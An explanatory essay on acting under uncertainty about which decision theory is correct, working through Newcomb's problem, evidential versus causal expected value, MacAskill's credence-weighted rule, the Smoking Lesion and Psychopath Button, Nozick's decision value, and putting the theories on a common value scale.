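# Acting under uncertainty about which decision theory is correct

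## Newcomb's problem and uncertainty about decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. Most decision theorists accept some version of the same rule, which is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the option expected to cause the best outcome, so its defenders use the probability that an option would bring an outcome about. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the option whose choice would be the best news about the outcome, so its defenders use the probability of an outcome given that one has chosen the option.

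The two questions have the same answer for almost every ordinary choice. A driver should fasten a seat belt on either view, for example. In a few cases the answers differ, and philosophers have argued over those cases for more than half a century. Someone who has followed the argument and is still unsure may have to choose anyway. The literature on what that person should do is much younger than the original dispute.

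### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case in 1960, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. One is clear and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside.

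The contents of the opaque box depend on a predictor who earlier studied the agent and forecast his choice. She put the million in the box if she expected him to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected him to take both. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), 99% of her past predictions have been correct. The agent knows all of this except what she predicted.

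| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists conditions that prevent misreadings of Newcomb's problem. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. She fills the boxes before the agent starts deliberating, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. She is as accurate about one-boxers as about two-boxers. The agent plays once, cares only about his own winnings, and values each additional dollar equally. The timing condition matters most, because if the agent's deliberation could still affect the prediction, resolving to take one box might cause the million to be there, and a causal decision theorist would also have a reason to resolve to do so.

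### Two expected values

The table seems to make taking both boxes the easy choice, because that yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the opaque box holds. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning, and it can go badly wrong. *Causal Decision Theory*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Paul Weirich revised in 2024, gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it. He concludes that he should not study, overlooking that studying makes passing more likely.

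So the probability of passing must depend on whether the student studies. EDT and CDT give rival accounts of this dependence. Schwarz remarks in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that each camp accuses the other of a mistake like the student's.

The evidential expected value of an act A is

EEV(A) = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, V(O) is the value of an outcome, and P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome given that the agent does A. The causal expected value is

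CEV(A) = Σ P(A ⇒ O) × V(O)

where A ⇒ O stands for the conditional "if A were done, O would occur". This is the pair of formulas that MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues use in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*. Causal decision theorists have other ways of making their view precise, but those give the same verdict about the two boxes. The two values can differ only where P(O | A) and P(A ⇒ O) differ for some outcome, that is, where an act is evidence for something that it does nothing to bring about.

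Newcomb's problem is exactly such a place. Given that the agent takes one box, the probability that it is full is 0.99. Given that he takes both, it is 0.01. So:

EEV(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EEV(two boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Evidentially, one-boxing is better by $979,000.

For the causal calculation, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Nothing he does now can alter its contents, so the same p applies to both options:

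CEV(one box) = p × $1,000,000

CEV(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

According to causal decision theory, two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of p, and the agent does not need an opinion about what is in the opaque box.

The stakes of a choice under a given theory are the difference between the values that theory assigns to the options. Here the stakes are $979,000 under EDT and $1,000 under CDT. The two theories conflict even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, because with these sums one-boxing has the higher evidential expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Neal uses this low threshold to describe Newcomb problems that someone could actually stage, with a predictor who relies on ordinary statistical patterns.

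### The case for each choice

The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. The agent wants only money and can decide which group to join. One-boxers like to put this as a taunt, asking two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so smart.

Schwarz gives an argument for taking both boxes that is very hard to refute. Suppose a friend of the agent helped to fill the boxes, knows what is in the opaque one, and has agreed to signal whether he should take one box or both. If the opaque box is empty, she will signal "both", so that he gets $1,000 rather than nothing. If it is full, she will also signal "both", because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed well-wisher would advise, and he can follow that advice without seeing the signal,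 even if he has no such friend.

Two-boxers also have a reply to the taunt. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket does not make them rich. Similarly, the successful one-boxers had a full box in front of them before they chose. They could take either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees that wealth in Newcomb problems does not vindicate EDT, arguing that the success does not generalise to other problems.

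Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour taking one box but reject EDT, are not persuaded that the predictor is simply paying people to be irrational. They grant that one can always invent a predictor who rewards people for following a silly rule, such as "pick the option that comes first in the alphabet". But they answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice she expects, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million.

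I think the exchange stalls because the two sides compare different things.

One-boxers compare what people who took one box got with what people who took both got, while two-boxers compare what the same person, facing the same box, would get from each choice. Both comparisons are accurate, and neither side has shown the other why its comparison should guide the choice. Neal, who would take both boxes in every case that present technology would allow, notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also finds no agreement, and blames this partly on authors who claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

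Evidential and causal decision theory also disagree in cases without a predictor. In one such case, two prisoners cannot communicate. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight. Schwarz supposes that a prisoner is 80% confident that his partner, who thinks much as he does, will choose whatever he chooses. By the evidential calculation, the expected sentence is 2.4 years for silence and 4 years for confession, so EDT favours silence. The causal calculation treats the partner's choice like the contents of the opaque box, and it favours confession because confessing saves a year if the partner is silent and three years if the partner confesses.

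### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), which holds that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which display the same answer when given the same sum, although neither affects the other. A reliable predictor must have some model of how the agent reasons, and that model is related to the agent's reasoning much as one calculator is to the other. The agent therefore chooses the output that would be best if it appeared in both places, and takes one box. FDT differs from EDT in the standard case where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the usual reading of EDT, one should refrain, because smoking would be evidence that one has the lesion. On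 FDT, as on CDT, one should smoke if one enjoys it, because a lesion contains no model of anybody's reasoning. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe FDT as CDT with two changes: the agent selects a rule for deciding instead of a single act, and counts logical dependence as a kind of causation.

### Not knowing which theory is correct

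An agent facing Newcomb's problem may be uncertain about facts, such as whether the predictor is right 99% of the time or only 60%. Better records would reduce that uncertainty. He may also be uncertain about morals. If he intends to give the money away, he may not know whether he owes more to his family or to strangers. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) gives an example of moral uncertainty in which someone with £20 knows exactly what the money would do if spent on a restaurant meal or on four bednets against malaria, but does not know whether he is obliged to give it.

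Suppose the agent is sure of the predictor's record and wants only money. He can do both calculations above correctly and still not know which should settle his choice. This is decision-theoretic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. A longer record of correct predictions would not remove it. It isn't a sign of carelessness either, since able people have long disagreed about the question. CDT has the larger following, but MacAskill and colleagues argue that, given this disagreement, nobody should be close to certain that it is correct.

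An agent who doesn't know which decision theory is correct cannot use the advice to do whatever the correct theory requires, even if he should follow it. MacAskill illustrates this with a doctor, Susan, who thinks her patient is equally likely to have condition X or condition Y and cannot find out more. Drug A would cure the patient completely if he has X and kill him if he has Y. Drug C would do the reverse. Drug B would cure him almost completely in either case. If a complete cure is scored at 100, death at 0 and the near-cure at 99, A and C each have an expected value of 50, and B has 99. Susan cannot follow the instruction to give the drug that will in fact work best, because that drug is either A or C and she cannot tell which. She should obviously give B, even though she knows it is not the best drug for this patient. Giving C would be reckless even if it happened to be the perfect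 cure.

So one sense of "should" depends on what the chooser knows. MacAskill claims that ignorance of the correct norms calls for such a "should" just as ignorance of the diagnosis does. This claim is open to dispute, since a diagnosis is a fact about a patient, while a decision theory is itself supposed to tell people how to cope with ignorance. But a variant of Newcomb's problem gives the claim some support.

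In the variant, which MacAskill and colleagues call Empty Box, the clear box contains nothing and everything else stays the same. An agent has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.9 in CDT and 0.1 in EDT. Under CDT the two options are equally good, because the clear box adds nothing. Under EDT one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $10,000. It seems clear that the agent should take one box, since doing so is no worse if CDT is correct and far better if EDT is correct. Yet if CDT is correct, the rule "do what the correct theory requires" permits either choice, so it doesn't reflect the advantage of one-boxing.

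The agent lacks a meta-decision rule, which is a rule for choosing when one is unsure which decision theory is correct. Such a rule selects an option based on the agent's credences in the theories and each theory's assessment of his options. The rules differ in how much of this information they use. The credence-weighted rule also takes account of how much is at stake according to each theory. Under My Favourite Theory, a simpler rule, the agent follows the single theory he finds most probable. An attraction of this rule is that it doesn't require comparing the theories' stakes. The agent in Empty Box finds CDT most probable, and the options are equal according to CDT, so under My Favourite Theory he may choose either.

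## High-stakes Newcomb problems and the credence-weighted rule

An agent who follows My Favourite Theory ignores how much is at stake according to the theories they find less probable. MacAskill uses a pair of extreme cases to argue that this is a mistake, first in his thesis and again in a journal article, *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016). In the article, he mainly argues that if agents should take decision-theoretic uncertainty into account, the dispute between EDT and CDT shifts in CDT's favour. He does little there to defend the view that they should.

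### A million lives and a stick of gum

In both cases a predictor fills an opaque box as in Newcomb's problem. The prizes are sticks of gum and wishes, and each wish would save a million terminally ill children. MacAskill calls the cases High-Stakes Predictor I and II, but they are easier to tell apart by what the clear box holds.

In Clear Gum (his case I), the clear box holds a stick of gum. The opaque box holds a wish if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. In Clear Wish (his case II), the clear box holds a wish. The opaque box holds another wish and a stick of gum if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty.

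| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Gum: opaque box only | 1,000,000 lives | nothing |
| Clear Gum: both boxes | 1,000,000 lives + gum | gum |
| Clear Wish: opaque box only | 1,000,000 lives + gum | nothing |
| Clear Wish: both boxes | 2,000,000 lives + gum | 1,000,000 lives |

MacAskill stipulates that the predictor is perfect, so an agent can be sure that the opaque box is full if she takes it alone and empty if she takes both. Under EDT, the choice in Clear Gum is between a million lives and a stick of gum. In Clear Wish it is between a million lives plus a stick of gum and a million lives alone, so only the gum is at stake. Under CDT, the contents of the opaque box are already settled, so taking the clear box as well adds a stick of gum in Clear Gum and a million lives in Clear Wish.

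In both cases, EDT thus favours taking only the opaque box, while CDT favours taking both boxes. MacAskill finds it obvious that one should take only the opaque box in Clear Gum and both boxes in Clear Wish. Neither theory alone supports both judgements. He explains them by saying that people give some credence to each theory and hedge, following whichever has far more at stake.

The perfect predictor is doing a lot of work in Clear Wish. Suppose instead that she is 99% reliable, and leave the gum out:

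EEV(opaque box only) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 lives

EEV(both boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 2,000,000 = 1,010,000 lives

Now EDT also recommends taking both boxes, so there is no disagreement to hedge against. Putting the gum back hardly changes this. Even if a stick of gum were worth a thousandth of a child's life, which is far too high a value, EDT would favour the opaque box alone only if the predictor erred less than once in two billion cases.

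Yudkowsky made this point in 2013, when MacAskill posted an abstract of the argument online (wdmacaskill (2013), in *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*). Yudkowsky replied that people take both boxes in Clear Wish because they doubt that anyone predicts perfectly, and that they find it hard to assume complete certainty even in imagination. A similar doubt affects Clear Gum, because someone who even faintly suspects that his choice might cause the wish to be in the box has a causal reason to leave the gum.

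In his thesis MacAskill answers that his intuitions stay the same if the lives of ten thousand children replace the stick of gum. In the revised Clear Wish, EDT favours taking the opaque box alone as long as the predictor errs less than about 0.5% of the time. At 99.9% reliability, EDT favours it by about 8,000 lives, while CDT favours both boxes by a million. In the revised Clear Gum, CDT would favour taking the opaque box alone only if the agent had more than 1% credence that his choice determines its contents. This is a much better test, because an objector must now attribute sizeable doubts to people, not just the trace of doubt anybody would have. But doubts of half a percent or one percent about a supposedly flawless predictor aren't outlandish, and one philosopher's report of steady intuitions cannot rule them out.

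### The rule and its threshold

The credence-weighted rule turns hedging into a calculation. The weighted value of an option A is

W(A) = Σ Cr(D) × V_D(A)

where the sum runs over the decision theories D in which the agent has some credence, Cr(D) is his credence in D, and V_D(A) is the value of A as D calculates it. The agent should choose the option with the highest weighted value. MacAskill calls the rule Meta Decision Theory and the quantity "meta expected value". For an agent who divides his credence between EDT and CDT, with c in EDT, it becomes

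W(A) = c × EEV(A) + (1 − c) × CEV(A)

The two terms can go into one sum because EDT and CDT apply different probabilities to the same values of outcomes.

In the money version of Newcomb's problem, with a 99% reliable predictor, the stakes were $979,000 under EDT and $1,000 under CDT. One-boxing therefore has the higher weighted value when

c × $979,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

that is, when c exceeds 1,000 / 980,000, or about 0.1%. A causal decision theorist who is 99.8% sure of his view should still take one box.

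That threshold depends heavily on the sums of money. *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the thousand-to-one ratio in Nozick's version is arbitrary. If the predictor is perfect and the agent values each dollar equally, the rule favours one box whenever the opaque prize is more than 1/c times the clear one. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in EDT should take one box at a thousand to one, take both at two to one, and be indifferent at ten to one. So we can't tell which theory someone thinks is correct just from his saying that he would take one box. The post suggests asking people for the lowest ratio at which they would take one box.

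The threshold also depends on how much the chooser values the money. MacAskill says he would be roughly indifferent between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,000,000. For him, the stakes are therefore about 99 to 1 in favour of EDT, and the threshold is a 1% credence in EDT. This is still very low, though about ten times higher than the dollar amounts alone imply.

### The Smoking Lesion and the Psychopath Button

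MacAskill puts the rule to work on two cases that philosophers have treated as refutations, one of EDT and the other of CDT.

In the Smoking Lesion, the standard case against EDT, Susan believes that smoking is harmless but that a lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer. She would rather smoke than not, whether or not she will get cancer. Most people think she should smoke. CDT advises this, but EDT, on the usual reading, does not.

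The Psychopath Button comes from a 2007 paper by Andy Egan, who credits David Braddon-Mitchell with the idea. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths and is almost certain that he isn't one. But he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Most people think he should not press the button. According to CDT, he should press it, because pressing cannot turn him into a psychopath and he almost certainly isn't one now.

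Some invented numbers show how lopsided Paul's choice is. Score the world as it is at 0, survival in a world without psychopaths at 1, and Paul's death at −100. Suppose his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.1%, rising to 95% on the assumption that he presses. Then:

CEV(press) = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) = 0.899

EEV(press) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−100) = −94.95

Not pressing the button is worth 0 on either theory. The stakes are about 106 times higher under EDT than under CDT, so a credence of 1% in EDT is enough to make not pressing Paul's better option under the credence-weighted rule.

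If intuitions about these cases come from hedging, they should change when the stakes change. MacAskill therefore alters both stories. In his new version of Smoking Lesion, the lesion makes people smoke before the age of 35 and then burst into flames on their thirty-fifth birthday, dying after several hours of agony. Susan turns 35 tomorrow. She has never much wanted to smoke, but today, on a whim, she would slightly prefer to have a cigarette. MacAskill thinks that she clearly shouldn't, even though smoking doesn't cause the flames.

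In MacAskill's new version of Psychopath Button, the year is 1890. Paul knows that the infant Hitler is a psychopath and what he will do if he lives. He also knows that there is exactly one other psychopath, who may be Paul himself. Paul is terminally ill with only hours left, and he slightly prefers living those hours to Hitler's death. MacAskill thinks that Paul should press the button. So EDT now looks right about smoking and CDT about the button, though each looked wrong in the original case.

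He also compares the stakes in the original stories. He imagines that Susan would smoke even if doing so carried up to a 10% chance of causing her to join the group at high risk of cancer, which suggests stakes of about 10 to 1 in favour of EDT. He thinks Paul would refuse to kill all psychopaths if doing so carried even a 1% chance of causing his own death, so the stakes there are above 99 to 1. The stakes in Newcomb's problem are about 99 to 1 by his valuation of money. This puts it between the other two cases, which would explain why opinion about it is more divided.

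These ratios determine the credence in EDT above which the rule follows EDT: about 9% for the Smoking Lesion, 1% for Newcomb's problem and less than 1% for the Psychopath Button. An agent whose credence in EDT is between 1% and 9% would therefore smoke, take one box and leave the button alone, which are all popular verdicts.

The range is also rather narrow. If an agent has 30% credence in EDT, the rule implies that he should not smoke in Susan's place, and hedging cannot explain why he might feel that she should. Some defenders of EDT think she should smoke, and they argue that EDT permits it. According to their "tickle" defence, an agent who examines her own beliefs and desires already notices the craving that the lesion produces, so smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Critics have used models of step-by-step deliberation to argue that the defence fails. Huttegger, in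 *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that it works for some deliberative processes, given an adequate understanding of deliberation. He calls the proposal modest. If the defence covers Susan's case, EDT and CDT agree about smoking and she has no conflict to hedge. But she might equally notice her whimsical desire on the eve of her birthday, and then neither theory supports MacAskill's intuition that she should refuse the cigarette.

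The causal decision theorist James Joyce has a different answer to the Psychopath Button. As Paul leans towards pressing, he gains evidence that he is a psychopath, and pressing looks worse, but as he leans away, it looks better again. Eventually his credence that he is a psychopath settles where the two options have equal causal expected value, which is at about 1% with the numbers above.

MacAskill objects that this makes pressing permissible, when it seems to be a mistake. He adds that if the button responded as soon as an intention began to form, Paul's credences would have no time to settle, yet our judgment about the case would be the same. He also points out that Joyce needs a separate explanation for Clear Gum and the burning smoker. These objections are fair, but Joyce's account can be combined with hedging, and MacAskill accepts that the two are consistent. If CDT ends in a tie,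 any positive credence in EDT breaks the tie against pressing, so the choice no longer depends on how the stakes compare.

He prefers hedging because it assumes little. People are already unsure about decision theory, whereas the rival accounts all add something new. Other theories that give the popular verdicts have counterexamples of their own, or depend on disputed claims about causation and free will.

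### Does hedging favour causal decision theory?

MacAskill argues that the attraction of one-boxing, which people have cited as evidence that EDT is correct, shows only that EDT deserves a little credence, because 1% credence in it can be enough to make one-boxing the better choice. A fair test of the two theories would have equal stakes, so he proposes a case in which the clear box holds $10 and the opaque box holds $20 or nothing. With a perfect predictor, EDT then favours taking one box by $10 and CDT favours taking both by $10. MacAskill, who used to call himself a "stark-raving one-boxer", has almost no intuition in favour of one-boxing here. He begins to find it attractive only when the opaque prize is about twenty times the clear one. By the reciprocal rule above, this corresponds to a credence of 5% in EDT, which is well within the range that fits his other verdicts.

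The negative half of this argument is good. Anyone who uses Newcomb's problem to defend EDT should first consider how much of the appeal of one-boxing comes from the million dollars.

The positive half, that equal stakes reveal an advantage for CDT, is weaker, because small prizes also make EDT more sensitive to doubts about the predictor. In the ordinary problem, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In the $20 version, the predictor must be right more than 75% of the time. At 90% reliability, EDT's stakes fall from $10 to $6, while CDT's stay at $10. A convinced evidentialist with some doubts about the predictor would therefore feel much less drawn to one box in MacAskill's equal-stakes version, without having given any more credence to CDT. And on MacAskill's own account, intuitions about what to do reflect the credences people already have.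 So a person who finds both boxes attractive at equal stakes has learned which theory he leans towards, but he can count this as evidence for the theory only if he also trusts that leaning.

MacAskill also responds to the taunt that two-boxers aren't rich. He constructs a case in which the agent's choice is itself evidence about which decision theory is correct. The causal and evidential versions of the credence-weighted rule then recommend different choices, and followers of the evidential version foreseeably save fewer lives. He infers that the taunt loses some of its force against CDT. This argument is indirect. When he wrote his thesis, MacAskill thought nobody had found a convincing case in which EDT itself leaves its followers poorer, but Wells claims to have found one in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. If Wells is right, causal decision theorists can return the taunt without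 relying on MacAskill's argument about uncertainty.

### Experiments on Newcomb's problem

Besides MacAskill's own reactions, there is some experimental evidence that intuitions follow the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues say that in a study they ran with some co-authors, subjects were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. They describe the result in a single sentence, without the number of subjects or the effect size, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is.

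People who hedge between theories would be expected to produce this result, but so would people who have never doubted CDT but half suspect that their choice affects the boxes, since a larger opaque prize gives them more reason to act on the suspicion. There is some evidence that such suspicions are common. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews older surveys that all found a majority of one-boxers. They made up 483 of 652 magazine readers in 1974, 17 of 19 subjects in 1979, and 65% of 40 subjects in 1992, when a computer program working from a database replaced the mysterious predictor. In the paper's own first study, most people again took one box. In its second, which did more to rule out backwards causation (a present choice affecting a past event), most took both. The paper suggests that non-philosophers are more likely to take both boxes the more firmly an experimenter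 excludes backwards causation.

That doesn't refute the hedging explanation, because people could both hedge and have confused beliefs about causes. But it means an experiment on stakes needs to measure what subjects believe about the predictor. Otherwise, a shift towards one-boxing could be a response to uncertainty about the facts.

### Nozick's decision value

Nozick noticed before MacAskill that judgments about Newcomb's problem change with the prizes, and MacAskill's pair of cases is a sharpened version of his. But Nozick drew a different conclusion. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) he proposed that a rational agent maximises an act's "decision value":

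DV(A) = w_C × CEV(A) + w_E × EEV(A) + w_S × SU(A)

The new term, SU, is the act's symbolic utility, the value it has because of what it stands for. For the two prisoners, staying silent may stand for loyalty. A prisoner who cares about being loyal could then have a reason to stay silent, even if his silence neither affects nor indicates what his partner does.

Without the symbolic term, Nozick's formula looks like the credence-weighted rule, but he wrote that its weights are "measures of the legitimate force of each principle" and do not measure uncertainty. He thought that no single principle was wholly adequate. On MacAskill's view, a conclusive argument for CDT should reduce the weight on EDT to zero. On Nozick's view, no such argument will be found, and an agent who had finished thinking about decision theory would still give weight to both. Nozick's proposal is therefore a rival to EDT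 and CDT, and an agent unsure about it could give it some credence alongside them.

MacAskill objects that Nozick's proposal leaves too much unexplained. If the weights are credences, it is clear where they come from and why one should add up the weighted values, since that is how expectations are calculated. Nozick does not similarly explain why EDT should have one amount of force rather than another.

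He also objects with a case called Four-box Predictor, which combines Clear Gum and Clear Wish. There are two opaque boxes, A and C, and two clear ones, B and D. The agent always takes A and C, and decides whether to add B, which holds gum, and whether to add D, which holds a wish. A perfect predictor has put a wish in A if she expected the agent to leave B, and a wish and some gum in C if she expected the agent to leave D. The table shows how far each option falls short of the best one according to each theory.

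| Boxes taken | Shortfall under EDT | Shortfall under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | none | a million lives and a stick of gum |
| A, B and C | almost a million lives | a million lives |
| A, C and D | a stick of gum | a stick of gum |
| A, B, C and D | a million lives | none |

Taking A, C and D is wrong according to both EDT and CDT. But it is clearly the sensible choice for someone unsure between them, just as Susan the doctor should give the drug that she knows isn't the best. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) say in *Moral Uncertainty* that there is an important objection to choosing an option that every theory forbids when another option is permitted by all of them. Here there is no such alternative, so their principle does not count against taking A, C and D.

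MacAskill wants to say that the agent ought not to take A, C and D in the sense of "ought" that belongs to EDT and CDT, but ought to take them in the sense that reflects the agent's uncertainty. Nozick can say only that taking A, C and D is right, because it has the highest decision value. MacAskill thinks this misdescribes the case. His objection will persuade people who already feel that the agent is compromising between possible answers. Someone who agrees with Nozick that both principles have force may reply that the agent has found the correct answer.

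### Cases where one theory is indifferent

MacAskill and colleagues also defend taking account of uncertainty without relying on any comparison of stakes. In Empty Box, the variant whose clear box contains nothing, CDT is indifferent and EDT favours one box. Almost Equal Amounts is its mirror image. The clear box holds $980,000, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is 99% reliable:

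EEV(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

EEV(both boxes) = 0.99 × $980,000 + 0.01 × $1,980,000 = $990,000

EDT is indifferent between taking one box and taking both, while CDT favours taking both by $980,000. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.9 in EDT and only 0.1 in CDT. It seems clear that he should take both boxes, because doing so loses nothing if EDT is correct and gains a great deal if CDT is. This is dominance reasoning again, with theories in place of states of the world.

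The credence-weighted rule also favors taking both boxes in Almost Equal Amounts, by 0.1 × $980,000, or $98,000. In Empty Box, where the credences are reversed, it favors one-boxing by the same amount. An instruction to follow the correct theory fails in Almost Equal Amounts much as it did in Empty Box, because it permits either choice if EDT is correct.

This argument is harder to reject than the one from lives and gum, but it supports a weaker conclusion. An agent can accept it and still refuse to hedge whenever his preferred theory has anything to lose. MacAskill and colleagues accept that these cases show only that some sense of "should" is sensitive to uncertainty, and they rely on the high-stakes cases to show that one should hedge.

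### My Favourite Theory and the parliament

A defender of My Favourite Theory could accommodate both dominance cases with a tie-break, letting the next most probable theory decide whenever the favourite is indifferent. But the tie-break no longer helps in Empty Box if the clear box contains even one cent, because CDT is then not indifferent. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in CDT must then take both boxes to gain the cent, although one-boxing is better by nearly $980,000 according to a theory he gives a one-in-ten chance.

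My Favourite Theory also depends on how the agent counts theories. Suppose he has a credence of 0.4 in EDT and 0.6 in CDT, but splits the 0.6 equally between two formulations of CDT that agree about every case he will ever meet. EDT is now the most probable theory, so he switches from taking both boxes to taking one. Under the credence-weighted rule the split makes no difference, because two credences of 0.3 multiplying the same causal expected value have the same effect as one of 0.6. My Favourite Theory does avoid comparing stakes between theories, which is why people have defended it for moral uncertainty, where comparison looks much harder.

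Bargaining models also do without comparisons. The best known is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, which he proposed for moral uncertainty. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and trade votes to decide what the agent does. In Four-box Predictor, EDT's delegates care a great deal about leaving B and hardly at all about leaving D, while CDT's delegates care a great deal about taking D and hardly at all about taking B. They would easily agree to take A, C and D, which the credence-weighted rule also recommends.

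A single Newcomb problem leaves them nothing to trade. If the delegates simply vote, the larger group wins, and the result is the same as under My Favourite Theory. If they can agree on a lottery, one standard approach is John Nash's bargaining solution, which multiplies the parties' gains together after raising each to the power of that party's weight, and picks the agreement with the largest product. Let t be the chance of taking one box, and let S_E and S_C be the stakes under EDT and CDT. Measured from each side's worse option, and assuming that the predictor foresees how the lottery will turn out, the delegates maximise

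(t × S_E)^c × ((1 − t) × S_C)^(1 − c)

The product is largest at t = c, whatever the stakes. An agent with a credence of 0.1 in EDT would take one box with 10% probability, whether the prize in the opaque box was a million dollars or a million lives. Bargaining makes the agent sensitive to stakes only when there are several choices to trade against one another.

When Yudkowsky asked how the credence-weighted rule differed from Bostrom's parliament, wdmacaskill answered that the parliament is unnecessary here. He said values are easy to compare between EDT and CDT, so an agent can take the expectation over them.

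## The Evil Twin case and a common scale of value

The credence-weighted rule adds causal and evidential expected values together, so it needs an exchange rate between them. In Newcomb's problem the stakes under EDT are 979 times those under CDT, which is why a small credence in EDT is enough to favour one-boxing. If we multiply every causal expected value by 979, the stakes become equal and the credence in EDT needed to favour one-boxing rises to 50%. A causal decision theorist couldn't object that the new values misrepresent her view, because multiplying all the values by the same positive number never changes which option has the highest. The two theories' recommendations therefore don't determine the exchange rate, so it must be set on some other basis.

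### Why moral theories are hard to compare

Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty have struggled with the same problem. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by wellbeing per person. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Toby Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, imagine quadrupling a population at the cost of halving its average wellbeing. This is wrong on the average view, but on the total view it is wrong not to do it, since the sum would double. Neither view settles which mistake would be worse, and several philosophers have concluded that such comparisons are never or almost never possible.

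One way to put two theories on a common scale is to find a judgement they share and base the unit on it. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues show how this can fail for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. Both theories imply that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one could serve as the common unit. Suppose the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length in years. If the women are 16, nine more years raise the value of a life from 4 to 5, a gain of 1, while the utilitarian counts a gain of 9, so one prioritarian unit is worth nine utilitarian ones. If the women are 64, the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit is worth between 16 and 17 utilitarian ones. The exchange rate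 therefore depends on the women's age, even though the theories agree in both cases that saving two is twice as good as saving one.

### One value function for both theories

EDT and CDT pass this test. In a footnote to his thesis, MacAskill observed that their recommendations match wherever P(O | A) and P(A ⇒ O) are equal, and he suggested using this large area of agreement to put them on one scale. If an agent is choosing between a certain $10 and a certain $20, and her choice is evidence for nothing else, the difference is $10 under both theories. The same is true of any other pair of outcomes, so the problem with Annie and Betty does not arise here.

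This shows that a one-to-one exchange rate is consistent, but not yet that it is correct, because doubling every causal expected value would also give a constant rate, of two to one.

A reason for preferring one to one comes from *The Evidentialist's Wager*, where MacAskill and colleagues propose that

V_EDT = V_CDT

so that both theories use the same value function over outcomes. A decision theory, they point out, doesn't tell an agent what to value. It tells her how to act on the values and beliefs she already has. EDT and CDT differ only over the probabilities. An agent who wonders whether correlations should guide her choice needn't have any doubts about how good it is to save a life. To double the causal values would be to claim that the same life matters twice as much if CDT is correct, and it is hard to see why anyone would believe that. (Theories that disagree about how to treat risk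 are harder to fit into this argument.)

The proposal has to work on any view of what value functions are, so MacAskill and colleagues defend it under two accounts of where these functions come from.

On the first account, the values come from outside decision theory. Suppose an altruist is certain of some ethical view about which outcomes are better and by how much, and accepts no further constraints on how she may act. She wants the best outcome and is unsure only whether to use causal or evidential probabilities. She takes the values for both calculations from her ethical view. If she is instead unsure which ethical view is correct, she should first settle on values that reflect this uncertainty, for example by averaging over the views she finds plausible, and then use those values in both calculations. If she used different values in each, at least one set would misrepresent what she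 cares about.

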